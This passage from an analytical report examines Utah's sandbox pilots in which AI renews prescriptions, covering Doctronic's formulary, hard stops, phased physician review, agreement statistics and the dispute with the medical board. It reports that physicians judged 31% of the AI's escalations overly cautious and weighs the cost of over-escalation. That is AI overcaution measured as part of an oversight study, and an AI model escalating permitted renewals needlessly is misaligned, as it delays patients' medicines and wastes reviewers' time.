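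Doctronic's agreement mixes the two kinds. The AI must escalate when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. The first sounds like a fixed rule, but the agreement doesn't give the thresholds or explain how complexity is measured, so an outsider cannot check it.

Fixed rules and language models probably work best together. If a patient on apixaban types that she takes Advil for her knee, a model recognises Advil as ibuprofen, and a fixed rule then sends anyone who combines apixaban with an NSAID to a physician. The rule is easy to test, so testers can concentrate on how patients phrase things. Doctronic also has a language model check its conversations with patients, which should catch some misreadings, though a second model may misunderstand the same sentence.

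Hard stops, which are fixed rules that the AI cannot override, matter most when a patient is trying to mislead the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says outside security testing found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system. It believes typical users are unlikely to come to harm, and it relies on hard stops to block access to controlled drugs.

### Tighter limits for acne and psychiatric medicines

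Nolla Health's acne app can start treatment as well as renew it, so the state has restricted it much more tightly. It may prescribe only eight medicines, all creams, gels or other topical treatments. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy forbids the AI to order oral medicines, including hormonal treatments and isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a known contraindication or organ impairment.

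Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that the company must miss none of these hard stops to move to lighter review. This condition is sensible because it treats a missed exclusion as worse than an ordinary disagreement between the AI and a physician. But the stops can fail if their inputs are wrong. The state sets the severity limit at 3.5 on a scale from clear to severe, and the app calculates the score from photographs of the face. If it scores a severe case as 3, the severity stop does not apply. The pregnancy stop depends on the patient's answer, and she may not know she is pregnant.

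Legion Health, another company in the renewal pilots, handles psychiatric medicines such as SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant. Its AI may not prescribe benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, it must hand over to a person immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, or if the patient asks for a human. August AI, which renews medicines for stable adults, also screens for suicidality, according to Holland & Knight.

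Doctronic's formulary includes five SSRIs, but its agreement doesn't specifically require the AI to stop for suicidality, mania or pregnancy. The company may well ask about all three, since its questions cover side effects and new medical events. On paper, though, a patient renewing the same antidepressant is better protected with Legion. The lack of a pregnancy stop also matters for lisinopril and losartan, two blood pressure drugs on Doctronic's list. Both can injure a developing fetus and carry a boxed warning for that reason, the most prominent type in US labelling. The state could easily fix this by requiring a pregnancy stop in every renewal agreement.

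### Does the formulary leave out medicines that need blood tests?

In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that Doctronic's formulary explicitly excludes "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring", and uses this claim to justify letting the AI work without a patient's full health record. The claim does not match the 192-line list attached to the agreement.

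| Medicine on the list | Usual monitoring | Rule the office proposed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone | Thyroid blood test 6–8 weeks after a dose change, then every 6–12 months | None |
| Spironolactone, for heart failure and high blood pressure | Potassium within a week of starting or changing dose, then regularly | None |
| Apixaban | Kidney function at least once a year; no routine clotting test | Screening questions before each refill, laboratory values on file, regular physician visits |
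| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Periodic tests of potassium, sodium and kidney function | Blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill, physician visit at day 90 |

The intervals for levothyroxine and spironolactone come from their US labels. Too much levothyroxine can cause an irregular heartbeat and thin the bones, even in a patient who feels well. Spironolactone can raise potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, again with little warning. Patients on either drug need blood tests for as long as they take it.

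Apixaban is a less clear case. Unlike warfarin, an older anticoagulant, it doesn't require regular clotting tests, but the 2023 American guideline on atrial fibrillation calls for kidney and liver tests at least once a year. European guidance shortens the interval for kidney tests to six months from the age of 75. The kidney results can also change the dose. In atrial fibrillation, the US label halves the dose for patients who meet two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. (Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys weaken.) If the 74-year-old woman weighs 58 kg and her creatinine has risen to 1.5 since last year's test, her usual dose is twice what it should be, even without the ibuprofen.

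The memorandum's examples suggest that "routine" monitoring means more than frequent tests to keep a drug within a narrow safe range. It names metformin and statins as medicines for which laboratory values matter, and mentions thyroid tests in the same passage. Metformin and five statins are on the list. The company's own questions about laboratory tests would also make little sense if no drug on the formulary needed them. A defender of the memorandum could argue for the narrower meaning because the list leaves out warfarin, lithium, methotrexate and digoxin, and those omissions do make it considerably safer.

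The list has other gaps because it names medicines without their strength or form. Hydrocortisone could mean a mild skin cream or the tablets that people with adrenal failure need to stay alive. Ketorolac, a painkiller, could mean eye drops or tablets. US labelling limits treatment with the tablets to five days, so a 30-day renewal of them would never be right.

A list of single medicines also can't prevent dangerous pairs. Apixaban and ibuprofen are both on the list, so the AI could renew either without breaching the formulary. Spironolactone and lisinopril, which both raise potassium, are also on it, and doctors often prescribe them together for heart failure, with blood tests to keep the combination safe. Preventing dangerous pairs therefore depends on the interaction check, which needs a complete list of what the patient takes.

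### Two removals and three proposed rules

The state has since taken flecainide and butalbital off Doctronic's formulary. Flecainide corrects an irregular heartbeat but can cause a more dangerous one, especially in people with damaged hearts. Members of Utah's boards of pharmacy and medicine had raised concerns about it, and the memorandum recommended its removal. Butalbital, a barbiturate used in a combination headache tablet, can cause dependence, yet US federal law has long exempted that combination from its controlled-drug rules. A ban on controlled substances may therefore fail to exclude a drug with some of the same risks.

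The office proposed stricter handling for other drugs that worried the boards. Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about signs of bleeding, symptoms that suggest bleeding in the skull, newly started NSAIDs or aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. A yes to any of these would send the case to a physician. The first fill would last 30 days. A physician would check kidney function and the continued need for the drug at about day 90, then review the case twice a year. The AI could not release a refill without current laboratory values on file.

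These are good rules, with two gaps. The office does not define "current", and the woman's year-old kidney test is right at the limit set by the American guideline. The proposal also omits ticagrelor, which is on the formulary. Like clopidogrel, it stops platelets from clumping, but it generally causes more bleeding.

The second proposal concerns corticosteroids such as prednisone. The AI could never renew a short course of falling doses on its own, because the course is meant to end and repeating it would restart the treatment. People who take prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and then every three months to check their blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function. The third proposal requires the early blood panel for chlorthalidone because the drug can lower potassium and sodium. Other diuretics on the list, including furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide, can do the same,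 but the office proposed nothing for them.

The changes to Doctronic's contract listed on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ page include the two removals and a change to the conditions for lighter review, but not the rules for anticoagulants, steroids and chlorthalidone. Doctronic may have adopted those rules anyway, because the memorandum asked it to document that the safeguards were in place, which it could do without a new contract. Pharmacists could not tell from the published terms whether the AI had asked their customer about bleeding.

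### The dispute over health records

Surescripts shows what pharmacies have dispensed, while the health record at a patient's own practice can show why a doctor prescribed a drug and what has happened since. The record may include test results, diagnoses, monitoring plans and a doctor's doubts about whether the patient takes the medicine properly. It may also show that a patient taking an SSRI has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters because antidepressants can trigger mania. Critics of the pilot object that Doctronic does not routinely have this record. The office gives three responses in its memorandum.

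- Option A is a hard requirement. The AI could renew only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record through a recognised exchange network, or if the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician on the first or second visit.
- Option B is encouragement. Doctronic would have to recommend sharing the record or, failing that, booking the free appointment. A patient could decline both, and Doctronic would note the reason.
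- Option C leaves the pilot as it is.

The office recommends Option B. It argues that Option A would add little safety, because the formulary already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most and a physician still reviews every renewal. It also argues that the AI would have about as much information as other common routes to a renewal, such as telehealth services and pharmacists' emergency refills. It expects the pilot to produce useful evidence, including reasons patients don't share their records.

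The first reason is the weakest. The formulary contains levothyroxine, spironolactone, apixaban and metformin, and the pilot requires review of every renewal before it goes out only during its opening phase. Once that review ends, the missing record will matter more, and the argument for doing without it will lose half its support. Even during the opening phase, a reviewer without the record sees test results only if the patient supplies them.

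The office itself undercuts the second reason, as the first section explained, by conceding that missing records matter most in long-term illness.

Option B would also produce one-sided evidence. Doctronic would learn why patients refused to share a record, but without the record it would struggle to find out whether the refusal led to harm. A stronger argument for Option B is that a hard rule might drive patients away from treatment. The office fears that Option A would most affect people such as those without a primary care provider. But Option A includes the free appointment, which is open even to people with no earlier record, so it would shut out only those who also refuse a call. Nobody has published a count of them. The dispute depends mainly on the size of that group, which Doctronic could measure within weeks by offering the appointment and counting refusals.

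The Utah Medical Licensing Board has a broader objection. It wants patients reassessed at every refill, which can lead to a change of dose, but Doctronic's AI may only repeat a prescription or hand the case to a person. Without blood pressure readings, it could fail to hand over a patient whose lisinopril is no longer enough. The Utah Department of Commerce replies that the AI asks patients questions and that a physician must evaluate them at regular intervals. The agreement says only that patients may have a "limited number" of refills before they see a clinician. Without a published number, it is hard to judge how much reassurance that offers.

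A better rule would make the records the AI needs depend on the drug. The AI could renew an antihistamine for hay fever without any record, but renew apixaban, spironolactone or levothyroxine only with a recent test result. The office's proposal for anticoagulants already works this way and is stricter than Option B.

### The apixaban patient under each option

Under Option A, if the woman's own practice shares its records, Doctronic retrieves them, which meets the condition. The AI can then see that her last kidney test was a year ago. Option A requires only that the record be available, so whether the AI acts on the test date depends on some other rule. The ibuprofen will be missing from the record unless she has told her doctor about it. If the practice doesn't share records, she may be safer, because she has to talk to a Doctronic clinician, who can ask about her knee, hear about the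 painkillers and order a blood test.

She has two days of tablets left and wants to finish quickly. Under Option B, she declines to share her record, ticks "privacy" as the reason and declines the appointment too. The AI continues with her dispensing history and her answers, as it would under Option C. The only difference is that under Option B the state learns why she refused.

The proposed anticoagulant rules would help her more than any of the three options. The AI would ask directly about NSAIDs, she would probably say yes, and a physician would take over. If she forgot to mention the ibuprofen, the requirement for current laboratory values might still stop the refill. But the proposal does not say how she would get apixaban in the meantime. Any rule that blocks an anticoagulant needs to include a short bridging supply, or it may cause the stroke the drug was meant to prevent. Long-term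 prednisone needs the same provision because stopping it suddenly can be dangerous.

### What a pharmacist can catch

The pharmacist is the last person who can stop a prescription before the patient takes it. In the renewal pilots, the pharmacist can send any AI-generated refill to a physician at the company that issued it, and the company has to provide a direct line. If the pharmacist asks, the company can also pass on the original prescriber's details, which it has from its prescription check.

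Pharmacists have some information that the AI lacks. They can take a patient's blood pressure, which Drug Topics (2026) notes is important when renewing lisinopril. A pharmacist may notice that a customer is short of breath, is badly bruised, or has ibuprofen in her basket. They may see that she last collected a 30-day supply of apixaban three months ago, which suggests that she has been skipping doses.

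Renewals are nevertheless hard for pharmacists to check. A pharmacist compares the new order with the old one, and a renewal is meant to match it. The woman's prescription would show the right name, the right drug and her usual dose. Pharmacists rarely have kidney results, and one who doesn't know about the ibuprofen is no more likely than the AI to notice the problem. If her daughter collects the tablets, or they come by post, nobody at the pharmacy sees her. Even when the faults were visible in the prescriptions or the patients' notes, the junior pharmacists in Shanghai, working alone, found only 55% of faulty prescriptions.

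No one knows how often pharmacists catch a bad AI renewal. Each company could help them by sending a short summary of what the AI asked and what it could not confirm. A note reading "no kidney result on file; patient denies taking NSAIDs" would give the pharmacist a reason to ask the patient again at the counter.

### The cost of escalating too often

Each escalation takes a physician's time and may delay a medicine. If the AI escalates whenever there is any doubt, reviewers may see mostly needless cases and start to clear them without much thought, as happens with drug alerts.

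Suppose that 1,000 patients request renewals and 30 of them need a clinician. A cautious system escalates 300 requests and finds 29 of the 30, while a looser one escalates 60 and finds 24.

| | Escalated | Needed a clinician | Did not | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious system | 300 | 29 | 271 | 1 |
| Looser system | 60 | 24 | 36 | 6 |

The cautious system finds five more patients but escalates 240 more cases, or 48 for each extra patient. At five minutes a case, that takes a physician four hours per extra patient, which is worthwhile to prevent a bleed into the brain but excessive to prevent a dry patch of skin. A single threshold for all 190 or so medicines on a formulary will therefore be too loose for some and too strict for others, so a company should set a separate threshold for each drug.

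Companies have a financial incentive to choose the looser setting. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, according to the law firm Dinsmore, so 1,000 requests bring in at most $4,000. If a physician costs the company $150 an hour (an invented but modest figure) and spends five minutes on each escalation, the cautious system's 300 escalations cost $3,750 and the looser system's 60 cost $750. The Utah office says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That may be true of the conditions for advancing to lighter review, but a company that charges a few dollars per renewal still saves money on every case that no physician reads.

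Escalating a case also helps only if somebody responds. Doctronic's agreement promises immediate physician attention for urgent cases but sets no deadline for the rest. If a company physician tells the patient to see her own doctor, and she has none, the escalation amounts to a refusal. The state could require companies to report how long escalated patients wait and how many end up without their medicine, alongside the number of cases they escalate.

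## Reducing review in stages: Utah's pilots

A company that charges $4 for a renewal cannot pay a physician to read every request indefinitely, so Utah's pilots begin with full review and reduce it in stages as the company builds a record. This is a reasonable way to introduce a risky product, but the milestones count only a few hundred cases. That is enough to expose a badly faulty system and far too few to show that serious harm is rare. The results so far also measure how often physicians agree with the AI, not how often patients are harmed.

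### The sandbox law

The Utah Legislature set up the programme in 2024 through SB 149, which also created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Utah Code (2024) provides for a "regulatory mitigation agreement", a contract that lets a company use an AI system even though a law or rule might otherwise prevent it. The contract can give the company time to correct a breach before any penalty, lower its fines, or set other terms to suit the product. For prescribing, the most important term is a promise from the state's Division of Professional Licensing not to act against the company for unlicensed practice, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The AI does not receive a licence, and the licensing rules still apply to everyone else.

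The office cannot grant such an agreement alone. The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign, and for prescribing that is the director of the licensing division. The state's medical board only advises that division, so it cannot stop an agreement.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the law requires every agreement to set out the limits on what the AI may do, the safeguards, the notices consumers must receive and the reports the company must file. By law, the office must audit participants while an agreement is in force, and it must report to the Legislature each year before November 30. An agreement's first term can last up to 12 months. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason.

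The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* explains that, before signing, an applicant gives the office a working version of the product to test and attack, along with its insurance and privacy documents. Outside clinicians comment on medical proposals. The office finds some of them through its *Call for Reviewers*, which offers no pay and does not require a Utah licence. Several Utah-licensed doctors or pharmacists assessed Doctronic's formulary, and the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that the company removed several drugs on their advice before launch.

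Doctronic's main evidence for getting into the programme was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The state later used agreement with clinicians as its main measure of whether the AI was ready for lighter review.

### Doctronic's three phases

The parties signed on October 23 and 24, 2025, though the heading of the published copy still reads "Draft Agreement". The public learned of the pilot on January 6, 2026, from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement reduces physician review in three phases:

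1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician checks every AI-generated renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals itself, and physicians read every case afterwards.
3. After that, physicians read 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the whole system once a year.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, which would leave out the stage when physicians review every case afterwards. The signed agreement requires that stage, and the contract changes the office has listed since then do not remove it.

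Phase two is the most informative phase for the state and the riskiest for patients, because it is the first time the AI's own decisions reach them. During phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal, so outcomes show how well the AI and the physician work together. In phase two, physicians read each case afterwards, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so. Requiring them to read anticoagulant cases within a day or two would add little work and make phase two considerably safer.

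In phase three, physicians would probably take months to notice an uncommon fault. Suppose Doctronic handles 1,000 renewals a month and a fault affects one in 200, so five patients a month receive a bad renewal. A 5% random sample would miss all five in about 77% of months (0.95⁵). A 10% sample would include at least one of them in about 41% of months, and the physician who read it would still have to recognise the problem. Sampling a larger share of anticoagulant renewals would improve the odds of catching the most harmful mistakes, and the agreement's wording ("a structured sampling approach") allows this.

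The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase but does not set the results it must achieve. In phase one, the company tracks the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Phase two adds requests for a human from patients and pharmacists. Phase three adds speed and customer satisfaction, which may be high even when a patient should not have received a renewal.

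Doctronic sends the office a monthly report with the number of requests the AI accepted and denied, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, users' complaints, a random selection of cases without names, and any adverse health outcome the company learns of. It must submit a final report, including incidents of harm and lawsuits, within 30 days of the end of the agreement. If it fails in any of its duties, it must produce a plan to correct the failure or lose the agreement.

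### From 250 patients to 250 prescriptions per group

The office has since changed the condition for leaving phase one. Each group of medicines now moves on separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move.

This closes a serious loophole, because under the old rule 250 renewals of antihistamines and blood pressure tablets could have ended prior review for apixaban too. The office's FAQ page does not define the groups, but the formulary attached to the agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes. If those are the groups, moving the whole list to phase two would take at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions, up from 250.

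Classes that broad still mix very different drugs. One contains apixaban and aspirin, so a run of aspirin renewals would count towards lighter review of apixaban. Another combines atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, with furosemide, a diuretic that can disturb potassium levels. Requiring a separate count for each higher-risk drug would solve this, though a rarely requested drug might then never leave phase one. That would be acceptable, since there would not be enough evidence to justify moving it.

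The new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the original agreement counted patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. A group could therefore reach 250 prescriptions with many fewer than 250 patients, which would provide less information about the range of patients than 250 prescriptions for different people.

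### The other companies

JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two other companies in the sandbox besides Doctronic, ElizaChat and Dentacor. Legion Health also joined with its psychiatric renewals. On October 5, 2026, the state launched three more clinical pilots, along with a plan to use outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

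Two of the three pilots involve medicines. August AI renews non-controlled medicines for stable adults, who don't need to contact the original prescriber. Nolla Health diagnoses and treats mild to moderate acne. The third, Expect Fitness, prescribes no drugs. According to Holland & Knight, its software assigns diagnosis codes from a questionnaire about pelvic floor problems and drafts home exercises, which licensed physical therapists review at first. HealthDay reports that August AI and Expect Fitness both need written approval before reducing human oversight.

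The conditions for lighter review differ considerably between the three companies with published figures.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Sampled review | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |
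| Required agreement with physicians | No published figure | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Legion's figures, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, allow disagreement in at most four of the first 250 cases and nine of the next 1,000.

Nolla and Expect Fitness run what the state calls care-pathway pilots, in which the AI assesses a new problem and recommends treatment. These pilots have stricter rules than renewals. The state requires two physicians' approval at first, allows no missed hard stops, and makes physicians review every reported adverse event or disagreement in the sampling stage. Each company must report a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to regulators within 24 hours, and any of these immediately returns the product to full human review. Doctronic's agreement has no such deadline or automatic return, although a mistake with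 apixaban could harm a patient far more than the wrong acne cream.

Nolla's 95% threshold is still lower than Legion's. The lower threshold is defensible, since two competent doctors might choose different creams for the same face and neither choice would do much harm. The bigger weakness is the small number of cases. If physicians agreed with the AI on 95 of the first 100 patients, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. The office cites a record of "hundreds of cases", which would be a better basis than the 100 patients in HealthDay's account.

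### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, for example when a patient needed new lab work. TechTarget reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the remaining 9%, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals.

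Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. The office welcomed that caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

Applied to 1,000 requests, the published percentages give these numbers:

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First physician agreed | 655 |
| | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
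| | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate (280) | Physician agreed | 193 |
| | Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

Based on these figures, if the AI's behaviour stayed the same in phase two, about 65 of the next 1,000 requests would go to a pharmacy even though a first physician would have held them back. A second physician would also have held back 22 of those. Many would cause no harm, but the state could use phase one to identify which drugs and patients such cases involved, and keep prior review for those.

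Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, which affects how precisely the agreement rate can be estimated. If there had been 250 requests, with 180 recommended for renewal, the true rate of agreement could lie between about 86% and 94%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The office had started an independent evaluation by the time of Fierce Healthcare's report, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists third-party evaluation as "initiated". By late October the office's FAQ page contained no findings from it. Until an outsider confirms the figures, they are the company's own, although the office says it verifies the important ones.

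The state has published less about harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. It added that, according to analyses supplied by Doctronic, the disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most minor-to-moderate risk on an established scale.

There is even less evidence of benefit. State officials promised to track medication adherence, access, satisfaction and cost, among other things (Medical Economics, 2026). By the three-month update, the office and the company had agreed to collect safety data first, and the office said it had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. Starting with safety makes sense, but the main argument for the pilot is that late renewals cause harm, and nobody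 yet knows whether the pilot reduces that harm.

### No serious harm in 250 cases

Suppose that a medication group completes its 250 prescriptions and no patient comes to serious harm. A simple calculation shows how much that establishes.

If every renewal carries the same chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* renewals all pass without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a rate as plausible unless it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest plausible rate therefore satisfies:

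(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 250 cases, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%.

| Renewals without serious harm | True rate could be as high as | Patients harmed per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
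| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The real rate of serious harm may be close to zero, but 250 uneventful cases are also consistent with a rate of one in a hundred. The original plan had 1,250 patients in the first two phases, and even if none were seriously harmed, the rate could still be about one in 400.

The limit also holds only if the 250 phase one cases resemble the ones that follow, and they do not, because a physician has checked them. A lack of serious harm in phase one is evidence about AI with prior review, but it gives the state little basis for deciding whether to end that review.

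A sample of 250 renewals may include only a few dangerous cases. If one apixaban patient in 50 had recently started a painkiller like ibuprofen, 250 apixaban renewals would include about five such patients. The AI might handle all five correctly and still miss up to 45% of such cases, since a system with that error rate would get five in a row right about one time in 20. (The 3/*n* shortcut is inaccurate for samples this small, so the 45% comes from the full formula.) Testers could address this by trying the system on several hundred invented patients with the same problem before it handles any real ones.

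Finally, the pilot could miss harm. Doctronic is required to report only the adverse outcomes it learns about, and a patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal will probably go to a hospital where staff don't know about the pilot. Every trial has to start somewhere, so these limits are not a reason to avoid starting with 250 cases, but completing those cases would not prove that the system is safe.

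### Why concordance is not safety

The state relies most on concordance, which is immediately available, inexpensive, and can be measured before any patient is harmed. But concordance can be high even for a useless system. If 95 of every 100 requests should be renewed, software that approves everything will agree with a perfect physician 95% of the time and miss all five dangerous requests.

In the table of 1,000 requests, Doctronic's AI matched the first physician's view in 655 renewals and 193 escalations, or 85% overall. The physicians would apparently have renewed 742 of the 1,000, so a program that approved everything would have matched them 74% of the time. The AI is evidently distinguishing between cases. But the 85% figure gives an unnecessary escalation the same weight as a missed bleeding risk, so the number and severity of wrongly approved renewals matter more than the overall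 match rate.

The 97% figure needs careful interpretation because the second physician reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, which could raise the rate of agreement but not lower it. The second physician might have questioned some of the 655 approvals if he or she had read them too. If both physicians had to approve, as in the first stage of Nolla's pilot, the rate could not be higher than 91%.

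According to the state's slides, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Without this comparison, people might take 91% agreement to mean that the AI is wrong 9% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because the AI can match only one of two physicians who give opposite answers. If they differ on 10% of cases, its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 95%.

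The comparison also casts doubt on Legion's target of 98% agreement between the AI and its reviewers. Doctronic's second physician overruled the first on about 6% of recommended renewals. If Legion's reviewers differed that much, even an ideal AI would average no more than 97% agreement with them. The company could then pass only by luck or because its reviewers had started to defer to the AI. A very high agreement target can therefore reward the automation bias that review is meant to prevent.

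But even if the AI disagrees with physicians as often as they disagree with each other, the disagreements can be about different things. Two physicians might differ over whether a ten-month-old cholesterol test is recent enough, while the AI differs from both by overlooking a bleeding risk. The state graded the disagreements as mild, which is somewhat reassuring, but the grading leaves out errors that both the AI and the physicians missed. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so a flawed interview could count as a success.

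Reading more case records can't show how often the AI's interview misses facts that patients would have told a person. Testing this requires gathering the information again. An independent clinician could phone 100 randomly chosen patients, ask about their medicines and health, and decide on the prescription without seeing the AI's answer.

### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected partly to being left out. In its letter of April 20, 2026, the board dated the agreement to January 6, the day of the public announcement, although officials had signed it more than ten weeks earlier. The board wanted people with medical training to review every proposal before launch, and it suggested that financial motives had outweighed patient safety.

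In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the proposal and that it included many of their suggestions. They denied any financial interest and invited the board to review pilot data and comment on future proposals. They added in a footnote that the board should have decided on such a letter in a public meeting.

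The board had the stronger case on procedure, since it licenses the state's physicians but learned about the pilot from others. The state was more persuasive in opposing immediate suspension, because a physician was still checking every renewal and stopping the service would have cut patients off for a modest gain in safety. But officials relied on that check in the same letter that described later phases without it. They did not explain what evidence would justify removing it beyond "consistent safety" in phase one.

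Doctors' and consumer groups then took up the board's objection. Public Citizen (2026) wrote to the office on May 13 that renewals are not low-risk paperwork, citing an article by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the New England Journal of Medicine. In June, the American College of Physicians demanded independently validated evidence before any renewal goes out without a physician's review. Utah could meet this demand and keep the pilot by publishing the outside evaluation first.

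According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford scholar who sits on the state's healthcare AI advisory group, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to a tool after its adoption, with less scrutiny than the original version received. Phased review does not solve this problem, and Doctronic is considering such changes. Adam Oskowitz, its co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians found overly cautious. Pavelle hopes to add more medicines, including some diabetes drugs that the company left out because they are injections.

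Tuning the AI to escalate fewer requests could help patients, since 87 of every 1,000 requests went to a physician unnecessarily. But it would probably also remove some of the 193 sensible escalations, and it would make the phase one results less relevant, because they describe the more cautious version. The agreement lets the office's director approve amendments to the company's proposal in writing, after consulting the licensing division. It does not require the company to start counting cases again after a significant change to the AI, though that rule would be simple to add.

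### What the state changed

The office kept the pilot running with changes. Besides adding the new count for each medication group, it removed flecainide and butalbital from the formulary. Its slides for the board also list outside validation of the company's data, better access to records and clearer terms on liability. The office set up a joint working group with the board, which now comments on proposals before approval. Nolla was the first company to meet the board before getting permission, according to HealthDay, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its prescription reviews. New applicants will also have to pass checks by outside evaluators.

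This is a substantial response to the complaint about procedure, but it does less to answer the clinical objection, because the plan to end prior review remains and Doctronic still has no published pass mark. The working group also has plenty to do, since the state used its slides to ask the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

The same slides show that officials have not settled on a permanent system. They list four possibilities: AI working under a physician's supervision, something like a medical licence with a supervised "digital residency", evidence from structured clinical trials, and oversight throughout a product's life. The phased pilots have elements of all four, including prior review from the first and a probation period from the second, but they lack the comparison group that a clinical trial would normally have. Utah could learn whether the AI is safer or more dangerous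 than the service it would replace by assigning some willing patients to the AI and others to an ordinary telehealth renewal.

### After the first year

Doctronic's 12 months ended around October 24, 2026. The agreement let the company request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the end. The office's FAQ page allows up to two extensions. In late October, the page still listed the pilot as running from October 2025 to October 2026 and described any continuation as the office's decision. It did not mention an extension or any medication group leaving phase one.

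As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the office extended the agreement or whether any medication group has moved to the next stage. The contents of the office's 2026 report to the Legislature, due before November 30, are also unconfirmed. If the office did not extend the agreement, the state's promise not to enforce its licensing rules has lapsed, and Doctronic's final report was due in late November. Either report would be most useful if it gave the number of cases for each medication group, the rate of agreement before any second opinion, and the findings of the independent evaluation.

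The state's plans for a permanent law are better documented. On November 24 the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, which the office says is open to change. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) says the draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. With an assistive system, a licensed provider decides on every clinical action. A directive system follows a written protocol approved in advance and can act before any provider has looked at the case. An integrated autonomous system handles diagnosis, treatment or prescribing with no "meaningful review".

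The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Doctronic's phase one could meet that definition, but phase two could not, even if physicians carefully read all 1,000 cases, because the patients would already have their prescriptions. Phase two looks like a directive system, and phase three might be either directive or autonomous, depending on whether the company's protocol counts as approved. Legislators will need to settle that question before they can say what Doctronic must do to send a renewal on its own.

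## Logs and audits

A log is a time-stamped record that software makes automatically as it works. An audit is a structured check of records and decisions against a stated standard, done by the developer, the deploying institution or an outsider. Utah's pilots will depend on both once physicians stop reading every renewal in advance, because mistakes will then have to be found after the tablets are dispensed, mainly from the record.

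Logs protect patients only if someone reads them. Doctronic's system could accurately record for a year that it renews apixaban for patients with outdated kidney tests without anyone noticing. Auditors also need logs because a prescription alone may not show the problem. The 74-year-old woman's prescription lists the right drug at her usual dose, so an auditor who saw only the prescription would pass it.

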